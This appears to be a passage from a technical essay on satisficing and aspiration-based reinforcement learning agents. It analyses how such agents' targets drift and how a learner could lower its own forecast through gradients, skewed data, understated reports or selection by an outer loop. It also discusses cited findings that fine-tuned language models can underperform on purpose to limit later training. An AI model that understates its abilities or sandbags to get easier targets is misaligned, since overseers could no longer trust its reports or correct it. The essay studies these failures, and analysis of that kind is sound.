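The method did poorly in the empty room. Dumas suspected that the low-aspiration agent mostly learned about standing in the top-left corner, while the high-aspiration agent learned about the way to the exit. Each would then supply good estimates only for the states it had visited. He didn't test this explanation, but he suggested training both sets of Q-values further on the states the combined agent visits.

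### Calculating the bounds from a model

An agent that knows how its environment works can calculate the bounds instead of learning them. In the 2024 planning paper, Dima and colleagues assume a finite model with known transition probabilities, in which the agent never returns to an earlier state. The agent can therefore work backwards from the possible ends of the episode to find which expected totals it can achieve from every state.

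With a single measure, such as the number of apples, the achievable totals form an interval, but the algorithm can also handle several measures at once. For example, a user might ask for ten apples or oranges, in any combination, at no more than €1 each, which constrains the number of apples, the number of oranges and the cost.

The achievable totals then form a region that can have a complicated shape, so the algorithm approximates it with a simplex, which is a triangle for two measures and a tetrahedron for three. Each corner is the expected total of one reference policy, so the simplex contains only achievable totals. At every step, the agent shifts the set of acceptable totals, and shrinks it if necessary, to fit inside the next state's simplex. Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals end up in the region the user asked for if that region overlaps the first simplex. The method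 also seems practical with many measures. In simulations with up to eight, the search for suitable reference policies took fewer than 2d + 1 attempts on average, where d is the number of measures.

An agent of this kind can't forget how good its best action is by not using it, because its bounds come from its model rather than from the rewards it collects. But it still depends on the model being right. Suppose the shopping agent's model is wrong, and packs contain 3 apples instead of the 2 it predicts. The agent believes the trip is worth between 1.33 and 2.67 apples on average, so its target of 2.5 seems to lie seven eighths of the way from the lower bound to the upper. At the market it buys two packs with probability 7/8, and it averages 3.75 apples instead of 2.5. When the target is fixed, a low estimate again leads to a return above the target.

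Dima and colleagues point out that a learning algorithm could approximate the values of the reference policies. They say preliminary experiments with a single measure suggest this is viable, but they give no figures. SatisfIA's project page reports no results with learned bounds either. Heitzig's profile page, *Jobst Heitzig*, lists no posts on aspiration-based designs after July 2024 and now advertises a project on "safety by empowerment".

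In his newer work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an AI system favors actions that increase people's long-term power, calculated from their chances of reaching various possible goals. The system has no aspiration level to place between bounds, so the 2023 runs remain the project's main evidence on learned bounds.

### Error or incentive?

Dumas writes that small Q-values early in training "incentivize" the agent to choose maximizing actions. He means that an agent with a low forecast and a fixed target has to pick its best action to get as close to the target as possible. No reward in these algorithms depended on whether the agent met its target, so this did not give the agent an incentive to shift the estimate.

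The experiments with separate bounds provide the best evidence that the low estimates were errors. The Q-values were already too low while Dumas was training the two bound-setting agents, before the combined agent had a target for the episode, so there was no such target to make easier. Slow learning is a more natural explanation, since the effect of a reward has to spread back through many estimates before it reaches the early states. The improvement between 100,000 and 1 million steps also fits this explanation.

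Another problem with the jointly trained version was that its estimates depended on one another. In the two-round example, a low forecast leads to a low target, which leads to a low return that confirms the forecast. This is drift, because no part of the agent gains from it and the agent misses the target its designer set.

The same example suggests that it would be dangerous to also train the forecaster on approval for beating its target. An agent that predicts 10 is just as accurate as one that predicts 20, so training for accuracy doesn't keep the forecast high, and even a small bonus for beating the target might be enough to push it to the bottom of the range. Dumas's experiments don't show how likely this is, because none of his agents received such a bonus. A direct test would train two copies of the rescaling agent, reward only one of them for returns above its current target, and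 compare their forecasts.

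## What happens when the target follows the agent's past returns?

Dumas's agents place their targets between predictions of the best and worst they could do. An agent can instead base its target on its past returns, raising it after good results and lowering it after bad ones. Economists have studied this kind of adjustment mainly to describe how people behave. In their models, the agent sometimes settles on the best option and sometimes on a poor one.

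### Aspirations that follow experience

The usual rule moves the aspiration level part of the way towards the latest payoff. Masuda and Nakamura (2018), in *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level*, write it as

new A = (1 − h) · A + h · r

where A is the aspiration level, r is the latest payoff, and h is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed. With h = 0.1, a waiter who hopes for $100 in tips and gets $60 will hope for $96 on his next shift.

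Börgers and Sarin (2000), in *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations*, study a learner that becomes more likely to repeat an action after a payoff above its aspiration level, and less likely after a payoff below it. If the waiter always hoped for $100 and the best restaurant in town paid $80, he would be dissatisfied everywhere and keep changing jobs. If his aspiration falls to $80, he can settle at the best restaurant. Börgers and Sarin show that this adjustment can improve long-run performance, but that it also produces *probability matching*, which Rivas (2011), in *Probability Matching and Reinforcement Learning*, defines as choosing an action as often as it is the best choice.

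Suppose a waiter chooses each night between two restaurants, exactly one of which is busy. The first is busy on 70% of nights and the second on 30%. He earns $100 on a busy night and nothing on a quiet one. His aspiration lies between those amounts, so every quiet night disappoints him, even at the better restaurant. Let p be his probability of choosing the first restaurant. After a busy night there or a quiet one at the second, he moves p a small fraction of the way towards 1. Otherwise he moves it the same fraction of the way towards 0. These movements balance on average when 0.7 × (1 − p) = 0.3 × p, which gives p = 0.7. He then averages $58 a night, but would average $70 if he always chose the first restaurant. Changing his aspiration to another level between $0 and $100 doesn't help, because quiet nights still disappoint him.

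The problem is how the waiter chooses. In *Learning to make risk neutral choices in a symmetric world* (DellaVigna and LiCalzi, 2001), the target also follows past payoffs, but the agent always picks the option most likely to meet it. If the target equals the average of all past outcomes and each option's outcomes are spread symmetrically around their mean, the agent eventually chooses the option with the highest expected value.

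For example, suppose a trader has two strategies with normally distributed returns. The safe one earns $10 on average, with a standard deviation of $1, and the risky one earns $12, with a standard deviation of $10. With a target of $8, the safe strategy succeeds 98% of the time and the risky one 66%, so he chooses the safe one. His average return then rises towards $10, and his target rises with it. Once the target passes about $9.78, the risky strategy is more likely to succeed. He switches, his average rises towards $12, and he has no reason to switch back.

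This depends on the target matching the average. If the trader aimed for 80% of his average, his target would settle at $8 and he would play safe permanently. Even if his average were $12, he would aim for only $9.60, which the safe strategy is more likely to reach, so he would switch to it and his average would fall to $10.

A target that follows experience can also get stuck when the results depend on someone else. In *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) model two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. A player changes his action only after a payoff below his aspiration, with a probability that depends on the shortfall. Aspirations follow payoffs and occasionally jump at random. If they adjust slowly enough and the jumps are rare enough, both players cooperate most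 of the time in the long run. Karandikar and colleagues also extend the result to some games of coordination and common interest.

*Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels*, by Tanabe and Masuda (2018), shows why some randomness matters. In their simulations, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Two players who start by defecting, with aspirations below 2, are satisfied. Without randomness, their aspirations converge to 2 and they keep defecting, although each would get 4 if both cooperated.

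A single mistake can free them. In the table, both aspirations start at 2, h is 0.1, and a player who is disappointed always switches. (In the simulations he switches only with some probability.)

| Round | First player | Second player | Aspirations afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates by mistake, gets 0 | Defects, gets 5 | 1.80 and 2.30 |
| 2 | Defects, gets 2 | Defects, gets 2 | 1.82 and 2.27 |
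| 3 | Defects, gets 5 | Cooperates, gets 0 | 2.14 and 2.04 |
| 4 | Defects, gets 2 | Defects, gets 2 | 2.12 and 2.04 |
| 5 | Cooperates, gets 4 | Cooperates, gets 4 | 2.31 and 2.23 |

By round 4 both players aspire to more than 2, so both switch, and their aspirations then rise towards 4. Tanabe and Masuda calculate that this happens only if h is below about 0.18. With h = 0.2, the second player's aspiration would fall back to 1.98 in round 3, so a payoff of 2 would satisfy him again.

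Starting points matter in other games too. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games*, find that many different outcomes can last, and that learning reaches each one from a sizable set of initial aspirations. When Masuda and Nakamura paired their learner with opponents who followed fixed strategies, its average aspiration was indistinguishable from its average payoff, which was about 1 per round against an opponent who always defected and more than 4.5 against one who always cooperated. The learner could do no better against either opponent. But the players stuck at 2 in the other simulations also had aspirations that matched their payoffs, so a match between target and results is no evidence that the agent is doing well.

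### Aiming for 80% of the last result

In a simple version of the apple-picking robot's loop, the robot always brings in exactly its target. It can pick 20 apples a day but starts with a forecast of 10. Its target is 80% of the forecast, and after each day the forecaster replaces its estimate with the number of apples the robot delivered.

| Day | Forecast | Target | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
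| 1 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 5.12 | 5.12 |
| 4 | 5.12 | 4.10 | 4.10 |

By day 10 the target is 1.07 apples. The same compounding reduced returns over the steps of an episode in Dumas's algorithms, but here it continues from one episode to the next without end.

The harvest drifts down because the system uses one number for two quantities. The target rule treats the forecast as what the robot *can* pick, but the forecaster fits it to what the robot *did* pick. The forecaster records each harvest correctly and gets no reward for an easy target. The robot brings in fewer apples only because its target is lower, whereas a factory manager caught in the ratchet effect holds back on purpose.

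An audit of the forecasts would make this worse. On day 2 the forecaster predicts 8 apples and the robot delivers 6.4. The forecast looks too high by the same proportion every day, and each correction lowers the next target. But the forecast was too low from the start as an estimate of what the robot could achieve.

A lower learning rate slows the decline but doesn't stop it. At a rate of 0.1, the forecast loses 2% a day and takes about 34 days to halve. Overshooting the target helps more. If the robot always beats its target by 10%, the forecast shrinks by 12% a day instead of 20%, and if it always beats the target by 25%, the forecast holds steady.

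Adding a positive margin, which puts the target above the forecast, reverses the direction. If the target is 110% of the forecast, the first four targets are 11, 12.1, 13.31 and 14.64. On day 8 the target passes 20, the most apples the robot can pick in a day. After that, the robot forecasts 20 apples each day, aims for 22 and delivers 20, missing its target by 2.

The two versions also respond differently when the possible harvest grows. If disease cuts it to 3 apples, both targets soon come down. If a good year raises it to 30, the robot with the 80% target never detects the increase, because it stops picking when it reaches its target. The robot with the 110% target climbs to 30, but only because it always tries for more than it has achieved, which makes it a maximizer in the long run. That defeats the purpose if the designer chose a target to avoid maximization.

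### A cap learned from past returns

Ünver Çiftçi, a researcher at Tekirdağ Namık Kemal University in Turkey, used past returns in a different way, to restrain the estimates themselves. Q-learning with neural networks is often unstable early in training. If the network happens to overestimate an action, the update picks out that action as the best one and passes the error on to earlier states. Çiftçi (2025), in *Sat-EnQ*, tries to prevent this by limiting how good the next state may look:

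y = r + γ · min{max Q(s′, a′), B(s′) + m}

B(s′) is a baseline learned from the returns of past episodes, and m is a small margin, which Çiftçi sets at 0.5. One version of the baseline keeps 99% of its old value after each episode and takes the other 1% from the new return. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the network's estimate for the next state is 50, but the baseline there is only 20. Ordinary Q-learning would move the current estimate towards 1 + 0.99 × 50, or 50.5. The cap limits the next state's value to 20.5, the baseline plus the margin, so the current estimate moves towards 1 + 0.99 × 20.5, or about 21.3.

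Four small networks learn in this way, each from its own stored experience. Çiftçi then trains a larger network to reproduce the average of their estimates, and trains that network further with Double DQN, a standard variant of Q-learning that has no cap. The finished agent is therefore a maximizer, and the satisficing rule only gives it a stable start.

Çiftçi compared the method with DQN, the standard form of Q-learning with a neural network, and used ten random starts for each task. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole and earns a reward for every step the pole stays upright. In Acrobot, the agent has to swing the tip of a hanging two-jointed arm above a certain height, and it loses a point for each step until it does.

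| Task and measure | Sat-EnQ | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole, average return | 354 | 249 |
| CartPole, runs below half of the best possible return | 0% | 50% |
| Acrobot, average return | −500 | −80 |
| Acrobot, success rate | 0% | 95% |

The cap seems to be what made CartPole training reliable. When Çiftçi trained the small networks without it and kept the rest of the method, the failure rate went back up to 50%. His theoretical argument is weaker, because he proves that clipping a varying quantity at a fixed level can't increase its variance, but the algorithm's cap changes from state to state. If two possible next states both have a best value of 10 and their caps are 5 and 20, ordinary Q-learning uses 10 every time, while the capped version sometimes uses 5 and sometimes 10.

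Sat-EnQ got a return of −500, the lowest possible, in every Acrobot run. Çiftçi attributes this to the conservative updates suppressing the exploration an agent needs to discover rare rewards.

The baseline suggests a more specific mechanism, though his experiments don't test this inference. Suppose the early episodes all fail and the baseline settles near −500. If the agent then succeeds once with a return of −80, the baseline moves up by 1% of the difference, to about −496. The final action of the successful episode gets a good estimate because no state follows it, so no cap applies. But when the agent updates the action before that, the cap limits the value of the state it reached to about −495. The high estimate therefore doesn't spread to the earlier actions, which look hardly better than failure. The agent then has little reason to repeat them, so its returns and its baseline stay low.

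This account doesn't explain why Double DQN, which succeeded in 90% of Acrobot runs on its own, didn't rescue Sat-EnQ in the last phase of training, when the cap no longer applied. The large network may have inherited estimates so poor that the remaining training couldn't repair them. A run with a higher baseline or a longer last phase would help separate these explanations.

The paper also contradicts itself about a second part of the training loss. Besides fitting y, each small network pays a penalty:

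0.1 × [max(0, B(s) + m − Q(s, a))]²

Çiftçi describes this penalty as encouraging estimates not to exceed the threshold B(s) + m, but the printed formula penalizes estimates below it. With a threshold of 20.5, an estimate of 15 gets a penalty of 0.1 × 5.5², or about 3, and an estimate of 25 gets none. The formula would match the description if the subtraction were reversed. This could be a misprint, but if the program used the printed version, it pulled every low estimate in a state up towards the same number and made good and bad actions harder to tell apart. In that case, the penalty as well as the cap might have contributed to the CartPole and Acrobot results.

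### Lowering a target that is out of reach

The trouble with both the robot's forecast and Çiftçi's baseline is that poor results lower the standard and the lower standard can bring about more poor results. Shinriki and colleagues lower an unattainable target in a way that avoids this compounding. They start from their satisficing rule for bandit tasks, *risk-sensitive satisficing*, in which the agent picks the arm with the highest score:

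I = ρ · (r̄ − S)

where ρ is the arm's share of all trials, r̄ is its average payout, and S is the aspiration level.

If two arms pay 1 unit with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and S is fixed at 1, the agent keeps choosing the weaker arm in 40% of trials. Its *regret*, the total expected loss compared with always choosing the better arm, therefore keeps growing by 0.08 per trial.

The adjustment rule asks how strong the evidence is against each arm that currently looks inferior. For an arm j with n trials, it calculates

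τ = exp(−n · D)

where D measures how poorly j's record would fit an arm as good as the current leader. (D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two payout rates.) When n is small, τ is close to 1, and it falls towards 0 as evidence against j accumulates. The rule then proposes the level

leader's average + τ / (1 − τ) × (leader's average − j's average)

It takes the highest proposal from the inferior arms but never exceeds the original level. If the two arms have averaged exactly 0.6 and 0.4, D is about 0.081 and the results are as follows.

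| Trials of the weaker arm | Adjusted level | Agent returns to the weaker arm once the better one has had |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 8 trials |
| 10 | 0.76 | 23 trials |
| 50 | 0.604 | about 2,900 trials |

The agent explores freely while it has little data, then increasingly favors the better arm. After it has tried the weaker arm 50 times and the better one 2,900 times, its regret is about 10. If S were fixed at 1, the regret after the same number of trials would be about 235.

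Shinriki and colleagues tested the rule on tasks with eight arms, drawing each arm's payout probability at random between 0 and 1, and averaged the regret over 1,000 runs. With the level fixed at 1, regret grew linearly. An agent that started at 1 and adjusted its level had lower regret than both the fixed-level agent and SAT-UCB⁺, a competing satisficing method. The adjusting agent also did better than SAT-UCB⁺ when its level started at the ideal value, midway between the payout probabilities of the two best arms.

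Each adjustment is calculated from the original level and the full record of payouts, so reductions don't compound. If the robot's loop worked like this, its target would stay at 8, which is 80% of the first forecast. The adjusted level also stays above the best average so far, like the robot's 110% target, so the agent can't lower its standard to match a poor record. The agent can still neglect a good arm after a run of bad luck, but the level gives it some incentive to try that arm again.

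There is not yet a proof that adjusting the level to follow past returns works in general. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi's proof of finite regret relies on a fixed level, S, between the true payout rates of the best and second-best arms. Each new trial of an arm changes the product of its score and the total number of trials by r − S, where r is the new payout. When S is between those two rates, this change is positive on average for the best arm and negative for every other arm, so an agent stuck on a worse arm eventually leaves it. An adjusted level can fall outside that range, and each adjustment changes all the scores at once. Once the averages are accurate, the adjusted level is above the best arm's true rate, so that arm's expected change is negative too.

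The rule can only lower a level that is too high, not raise one so low that the agent settles for a worse arm. Shinriki and colleagues also tested it only with fixed payout rates. If the weaker arm in the table improved from 0.4 to 0.9 just after its fiftieth trial, the agent would learn nothing about the change until it tried the arm again, which could be nearly 2,900 trials later. One success would then raise the arm's average only from 0.40 to 0.41.

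## By what routes can a learner shift its own estimates?

An agent can benefit from an easier target only if something changes its forecast. Training may adjust the forecaster's parameters to reduce the evaluator's loss, or the policy may change the data from which the forecaster learns. Some agents state their forecasts explicitly and can state a different number. An outer training loop, which compares whole agents and copies the best ones, may also favor agents with low forecasts.

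### Through the gradient

Neural networks learn by *gradient descent*. The training program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss.

Suppose the apple-picking robot forecasts 10 apples, which sets its target at 8, but picks only 4. The evaluator charges it the squared miss, (4 − 8)² = 16. If the forecast v is a single adjustable number, the loss is (4 − 0.8v)², and its slope at v = 10 is

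2 × (4 − 8) × (−0.8) = 6.4

With a learning rate of 0.1, the forecast falls by 0.64 to 9.36. The target falls to about 7.5 and the loss to about 12.2, although the robot still has only 4 apples. If the program instead treats the target as a constant 8 when it calculates the slope, the slope is zero and the forecast stays at 10.

Repeated steps of the first kind take the forecast to 5, where the target equals the harvest and the loss is zero. An accurate forecast would be 4. Adding an equally weighted penalty for inaccuracy, (v − 4)², brings the forecast only part of the way back, to about 4.39. If the evaluator gave one point for each apple above the target instead of penalizing misses, the forecast would settle at 3.6 under the same accuracy penalty.

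Reinforcement learning has long had two versions of its basic update, which differ in whether they treat the target as a constant. In Q-learning, each estimate moves towards a target y that is itself largely an estimate. The ordinary update treats y as a constant, and is called a *semi-gradient* update because it ignores part of the slope. *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) proposed the *residual gradient*, which also differentiates through y.

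In the earlier Q-learning example, the ordinary update raised an estimate from 10 to 10.28. The residual gradient does that too, but it also lowers the next state's estimate from 12 to about 11.75. This helps close the gap between the first estimate and the target y, even though the agent has learned nothing new about the next state.

Baird had good reason to do this, because ordinary updates can diverge when a network replaces the table of Q-values. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026) still describes this instability as a general problem. In a predictable task, later rewards also pull the next state's estimate back towards the truth. Nothing similar corrects the robot's forecast if the evaluator's loss is the only thing that trains it.

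### Stop-gradients, delayed copies and shared layers

A *stop-gradient* tells the learner to treat a calculated number as a constant when computing slopes. *AdamO* (2026) argues that it is part of an algorithm's definition, not just an implementation detail. The robot's loss is (4 − 0.8v)² with or without the stop-gradient, so the formula alone doesn't show whether the forecast would fall to 9.36 or stay at 10. The stop-gradient also changes where learning ends. *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (2026) shows that updates with a stop-gradient settle where the remaining part of the slope is zero. With the accuracy penalty and a stop-gradient on the target, the robot's forecast therefore settles at 4 instead of 4.39.

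A stop-gradient does not hold the target still, because the forecaster goes on learning from harvests.

A *target network*, which is a delayed copy of the network that produces the estimates, slows this movement. The agent uses the copy to calculate the target y. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) recounts that the deep Q-network made a fresh copy at regular intervals, while a later method, DDPG, blended a little of the current network into the copy at every step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the delay as a compromise, since learning may become unstable if y changes at every step and can't progress if y never changes.

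A designer could calculate the robot's aspiration level from a delayed copy of its forecaster. Suppose the copy takes in 1% of the current forecast at each step, and the current forecast drops from 10 to 5 and stays there. After 100 steps the copy's forecast is about 6.8, and the target is about 5.5. The target will eventually reach 4, the level it would have dropped to immediately without the copy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the usual target networks, which make learning steadier but do not change the values it converges to. A delay therefore protects the target from an agent that values only the near future, but a patient agent can wait for the target to fall.

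Shared parameters can raise a learner's forecast even when the target is blocked. The policy and the forecaster often use the same early layers of a network, as *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Suppose the robot's forecast is 5h and its harvest is 2h, where h is a shared parameter. If h is 2, the robot forecasts 10 apples and picks 4. With the target blocked at 8, the loss is (2h − 8)², and a step with a learning rate of 0.01 raises h to 2.16. The robot now picks 4.32 apples, which is an improvement the designer wanted. But its forecast also rises to 10.8 and its next target to 8.64, although its harvests gave no evidence that it could pick more than 10.

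This movement is drift, because the gradient contains no term for the effect of the forecast on the target. Training therefore doesn't steer the forecast towards an easier one, and with different weights the forecast could have moved either way. Using separate networks for the policy and the forecaster avoids the problem. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) separates them for a different reason: a policy that shares the forecaster's detailed features tends to do worse on new tasks.

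### A baseline that leaves the policy alone

Many agents compare their results with their own forecasts but have no incentive to lower those forecasts. A *policy-gradient* method adjusts the policy directly, making an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. Most versions first subtract a *baseline* from the return, usually the value estimate for the current state. A lower forecast then makes every result look better, as a lower quota does for a salesman, but it doesn't change the average update.

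Write π(a|s) for the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and ∇ for the slope with respect to the policy's parameters. The expected update is

E[(g − b) ∇log π(a|s)] = E[g ∇log π(a|s)] − b · Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s)

Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = Σ ∇π(a|s) = ∇ Σ π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all actions. The action probabilities always add up to 1, so the slope of their total is zero and the baseline drops out.

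Suppose an agent chooses with equal probability between two actions, which return 6 and 4, and raising one parameter makes the better action more likely. The slope of log π is then +½ for the better action and −½ for the worse one.

| Baseline | Update after a return of 6 | Update after a return of 4 | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3 | −2 | +0.5 |
| 5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 10 | −2 | +3 | +0.5 |

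An accurate baseline makes the updates less erratic, which is why *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* and many other systems use one. If the baseline is inaccurate, learning is noisier, but its average direction stays the same.

The result holds only if the baseline doesn't depend on the action the agent then takes, though it may vary with the state, and if the actions come from the policy that the program is updating. The program must also treat b as a constant. If it trained every parameter to increase g − b, it could succeed by lowering b, and g − b would become the surplus payoff that rewards a low forecast.

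Finally, the forecast must only be subtracted from the reward, not used in any other way. Suppose the evaluator instead gives the agent 1 point for reaching 80% of its forecast. With a forecast of 7, the target is 5.6, so only the better action passes and the average update is +0.25. Both actions pass with a forecast of 5 and both fail with a forecast of 10, so in either case the average update is zero and the agent learns nothing about which action is better.

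An agent that cares about its surplus over several days also breaks the first condition. Today's harvest affects tomorrow's forecast, so tomorrow's baseline depends on what the agent does today.

### Through the data

Because the forecaster learns from the policy's episodes, the policy can influence it in two ways. One is to perform badly. If the robot starts with a forecast of 50 apples and picks 26 instead of 44, a forecaster with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers its forecast to 47.6 instead of 49.4.

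The other route is to avoid situations that would raise the estimate. Suppose young trees in the north field have begun to bear fruit. A morning there would give the forecaster evidence that the robot can pick far more than 50 apples, and the target would go up. If the robot stays in the south field, it keeps its old target without ever picking poorly. Similarly, an office worker may keep his light workload by turning down a difficult assignment, because his boss never finds out how much he could handle.

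A stop-gradient can't close this route. The forecaster is working correctly when it fits the data it has, and training it harder for accuracy only makes it fit that data more closely. Poor or narrow data also doesn't show that the policy gained from it, since the baker's forecasts fell in the same way by accident. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that language models fine-tuned to underperform could limit what later reinforcement learning taught them, so the route can work at least when researchers train a model to use it.

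### Checking a diagram for incentives

A designer can look for such a route before training. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows show what affects what and special nodes mark the agent's decision and its reward. In their terms, an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a quantity X if it can affect its reward by influencing X.

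The test for such an incentive supposes that an agent behaves optimally but X alone responds as though the agent had made a different decision, while the actual decision's other effects stay the same. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, some alternative decision would change the expected reward in this way.

Everitt and colleagues prove that the arrows are enough to show where an incentive is possible. In a diagram with one decision, an instrumental control incentive on X can arise if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the reward. For the robot, one such chain is

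action → harvest data → forecast → tomorrow's target → tomorrow's reward

The forecast lies on this chain, so according to the diagram, the robot could have an incentive to control it. If the robot's objective counts only today's reward, the chain no longer reaches the objective, because yesterday's forecast has already set today's target.

If the robot earns a point for each apple above its target, it has an incentive to lower that target. After a harvest of 44, tomorrow's target is 80% of 49.4, or 39.52. If the robot still picked 44 but the forecaster learned as though it had picked 26, the target would be 38.08, and tomorrow's reward would be 1.44 points higher.

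But the robot shouldn't hold back. It loses 18 points today by picking 26 apples instead of 44. The effect on the forecast fades by a tenth each day, so the easier targets are worth 14.4 points in total, even if the robot doesn't discount the future. If picking each apple also used battery charge worth more than 0.2 points, holding back would be better, although the arrows would be the same. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of incentives. The method also requires the designer to know the causal relationships, and it has trouble with relationships that change over time.

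Everitt and colleagues' main example is a system that recommends posts to a user and earns a reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence what he clicks on, so the system has an incentive to change his opinions. They suggest rewarding it for predicted clicks instead, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Changing his opinions then doesn't increase the system's reward, provided that the predictions don't already include the effects of earlier posts.

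A stop-gradient leaves every causal link in place, including the one from forecast to target, and only excludes that link from the gradient calculation. Any other process that can find the gain from a low forecast could still exploit it.

### Through an explicit report

Like the salesman, a language model can lower its target by stating a smaller number. If it has to predict how many of 20 software bugs it will fix, it can answer 10 even if its internal calculations give 15. If the target is 80% of the forecast, it then has to fix 8 bugs instead of 12.

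For a policy-gradient method, the report is an action like any other. If answering 10 leads to approval more often than answering 15, training makes 10 more likely, even with a stop-gradient between the report and the target. The diagram is shorter than the robot's because the action affects the report, the target and the reward within the same episode, so even an agent that values only the present episode can use this route. The designer could discourage low reports by rewarding accuracy, but that reward would have to outweigh the value of an easier target.

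Lying in this way doesn't necessarily damage the agent's knowledge. The language model may still contain an accurate estimate that it doesn't report, whereas the robot that holds back eventually trains its forecaster to predict a false number.

### Through selection by an outer loop

Many training programs also compare several learners and keep the better ones. In *population-based training*, for example, learners train in parallel. After a fixed number of steps, the program replaces all the parameters of the worst 20% with those of the best 20% and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate.

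Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether this outer loop can make learners change their own future data to improve their scores. They had raised the possibility in a workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*. They call an incentive *hidden* if it exists but the learner behaves as though it didn't. By this definition, a stop-gradient hides the robot's incentive to lower its forecast.

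The first test is a prediction task. At every step the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error, so its best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. The learner therefore has to accept a higher expected loss at one step to make the next step easier to predict.

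In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. It receives these rewards:

| Previous action | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −½. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should defect. Cooperating corresponds to holding back under the ratchet effect.

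Ordinary gradient learners passed both tests and almost never sacrificed a present reward for a later one. They often failed with population-based training, especially in large populations with short intervals between rounds of copying. Krueger and colleagues used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 in the second test. Population-based training left the loss and the rewards unchanged, and each learner still ignored the future in its own updates.

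An outer loop that sums rewards over several steps can favor patience. More surprisingly, population-based training produced cooperation even when it compared learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the step before, so it tends to have the higher reward when the program compares scores. To separate this effect from that of summing rewards over several steps, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used an ordinary policy gradient on the summed rewards. This version produced cooperation only when the sum covered more than one step.

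In another control experiment, with no outer loop, Krueger and colleagues gave a Q-learner a discount factor of zero and made it pick a random action 10% of the time. In 10 of 30 runs it learned to cooperate most of the time. It usually repeated its last action, so most of its experience of each action came just after it had taken that same action, which made cooperation look better than it was. This is the data route again, and it is a case of drift, because an agent that gives future reward no weight had nothing to gain. The result also depended on starting the agent with one artificial memory of defecting and in a state where it had just cooperated. Without that start, it always learned to defect.

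Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Seeing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who liked the top article became more loyal to the service. The program trained 20 recommenders at a time and selected those that best predicted which article a user would choose. Over 20 trials, selection made accuracy improve faster, but it also made the users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Selection increased these shifts only among recommenders with accuracy above 60% and reduced them at lower accuracy, so a designer who tests only weak learners may be falsely reassured.

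*Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) trained coding models by selecting on later outcomes. As the models' overall performance improved, the share of problems they solved at the first attempt fell to zero. The paper attributes this to failed attempts providing useful information and debugging carrying no penalty. This resembles an agent that sacrifices an early score for a better later one, but the models were not selected using a value estimate. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends the theory of performative prediction to data that shift partly because of the learner and partly for outside reasons.

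For an agent that sets its own target, selection can work more directly than in Krueger's tests. Suppose two robots each pick 44 apples, but one forecast 50 and the other 40. Their targets are 40 and 32, so their surpluses are 4 and 12. An outer loop that selects on surplus copies the second robot, including the parameters that produced its low forecast. This happens even if neither robot picks fewer apples than it could or gives any weight to future reward, and a stop-gradient inside each robot would not prevent it.

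### Swapping environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*. The program runs as many copies of the environment as there are learners, and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. If a learner cooperates, the next learner to arrive in that copy gets the benefit. This weakens selection for cooperation, because the learner that cooperated doesn't score higher for it.

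Swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of ordinary learners in both tests, although agents in a population of 10 with copying after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With swapping, the Q-learner did not settle on cooperation in any run. But in the news simulation, swapping had no significant effect on the shifts under population-based training, and it made learning worse without that training. Krueger and colleagues consider the method unsuitable there because the copies diverge, so a recommender that suits one set of users may not suit the next.

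In the prisoner's dilemma, the benefit of cooperating stays in the environment when the learner leaves. An orchard robot's forecast, however, is part of its own parameters, so a robot that moves to another orchard takes its low forecast and easy target with it. Swapping robots between orchards could remove this advantage only if each orchard kept its own forecaster and the next robot to arrive had to meet that forecaster's target.

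## What happens when the forecast changes the outcome it predicts?

A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy gains nothing from an easy target in itself. But if its forecast sets the robot's target, the forecast also affects how many apples the robot picks. Like the baker's forecast, it is performative, so it is accurate only if it is still correct after the robot responds to it.

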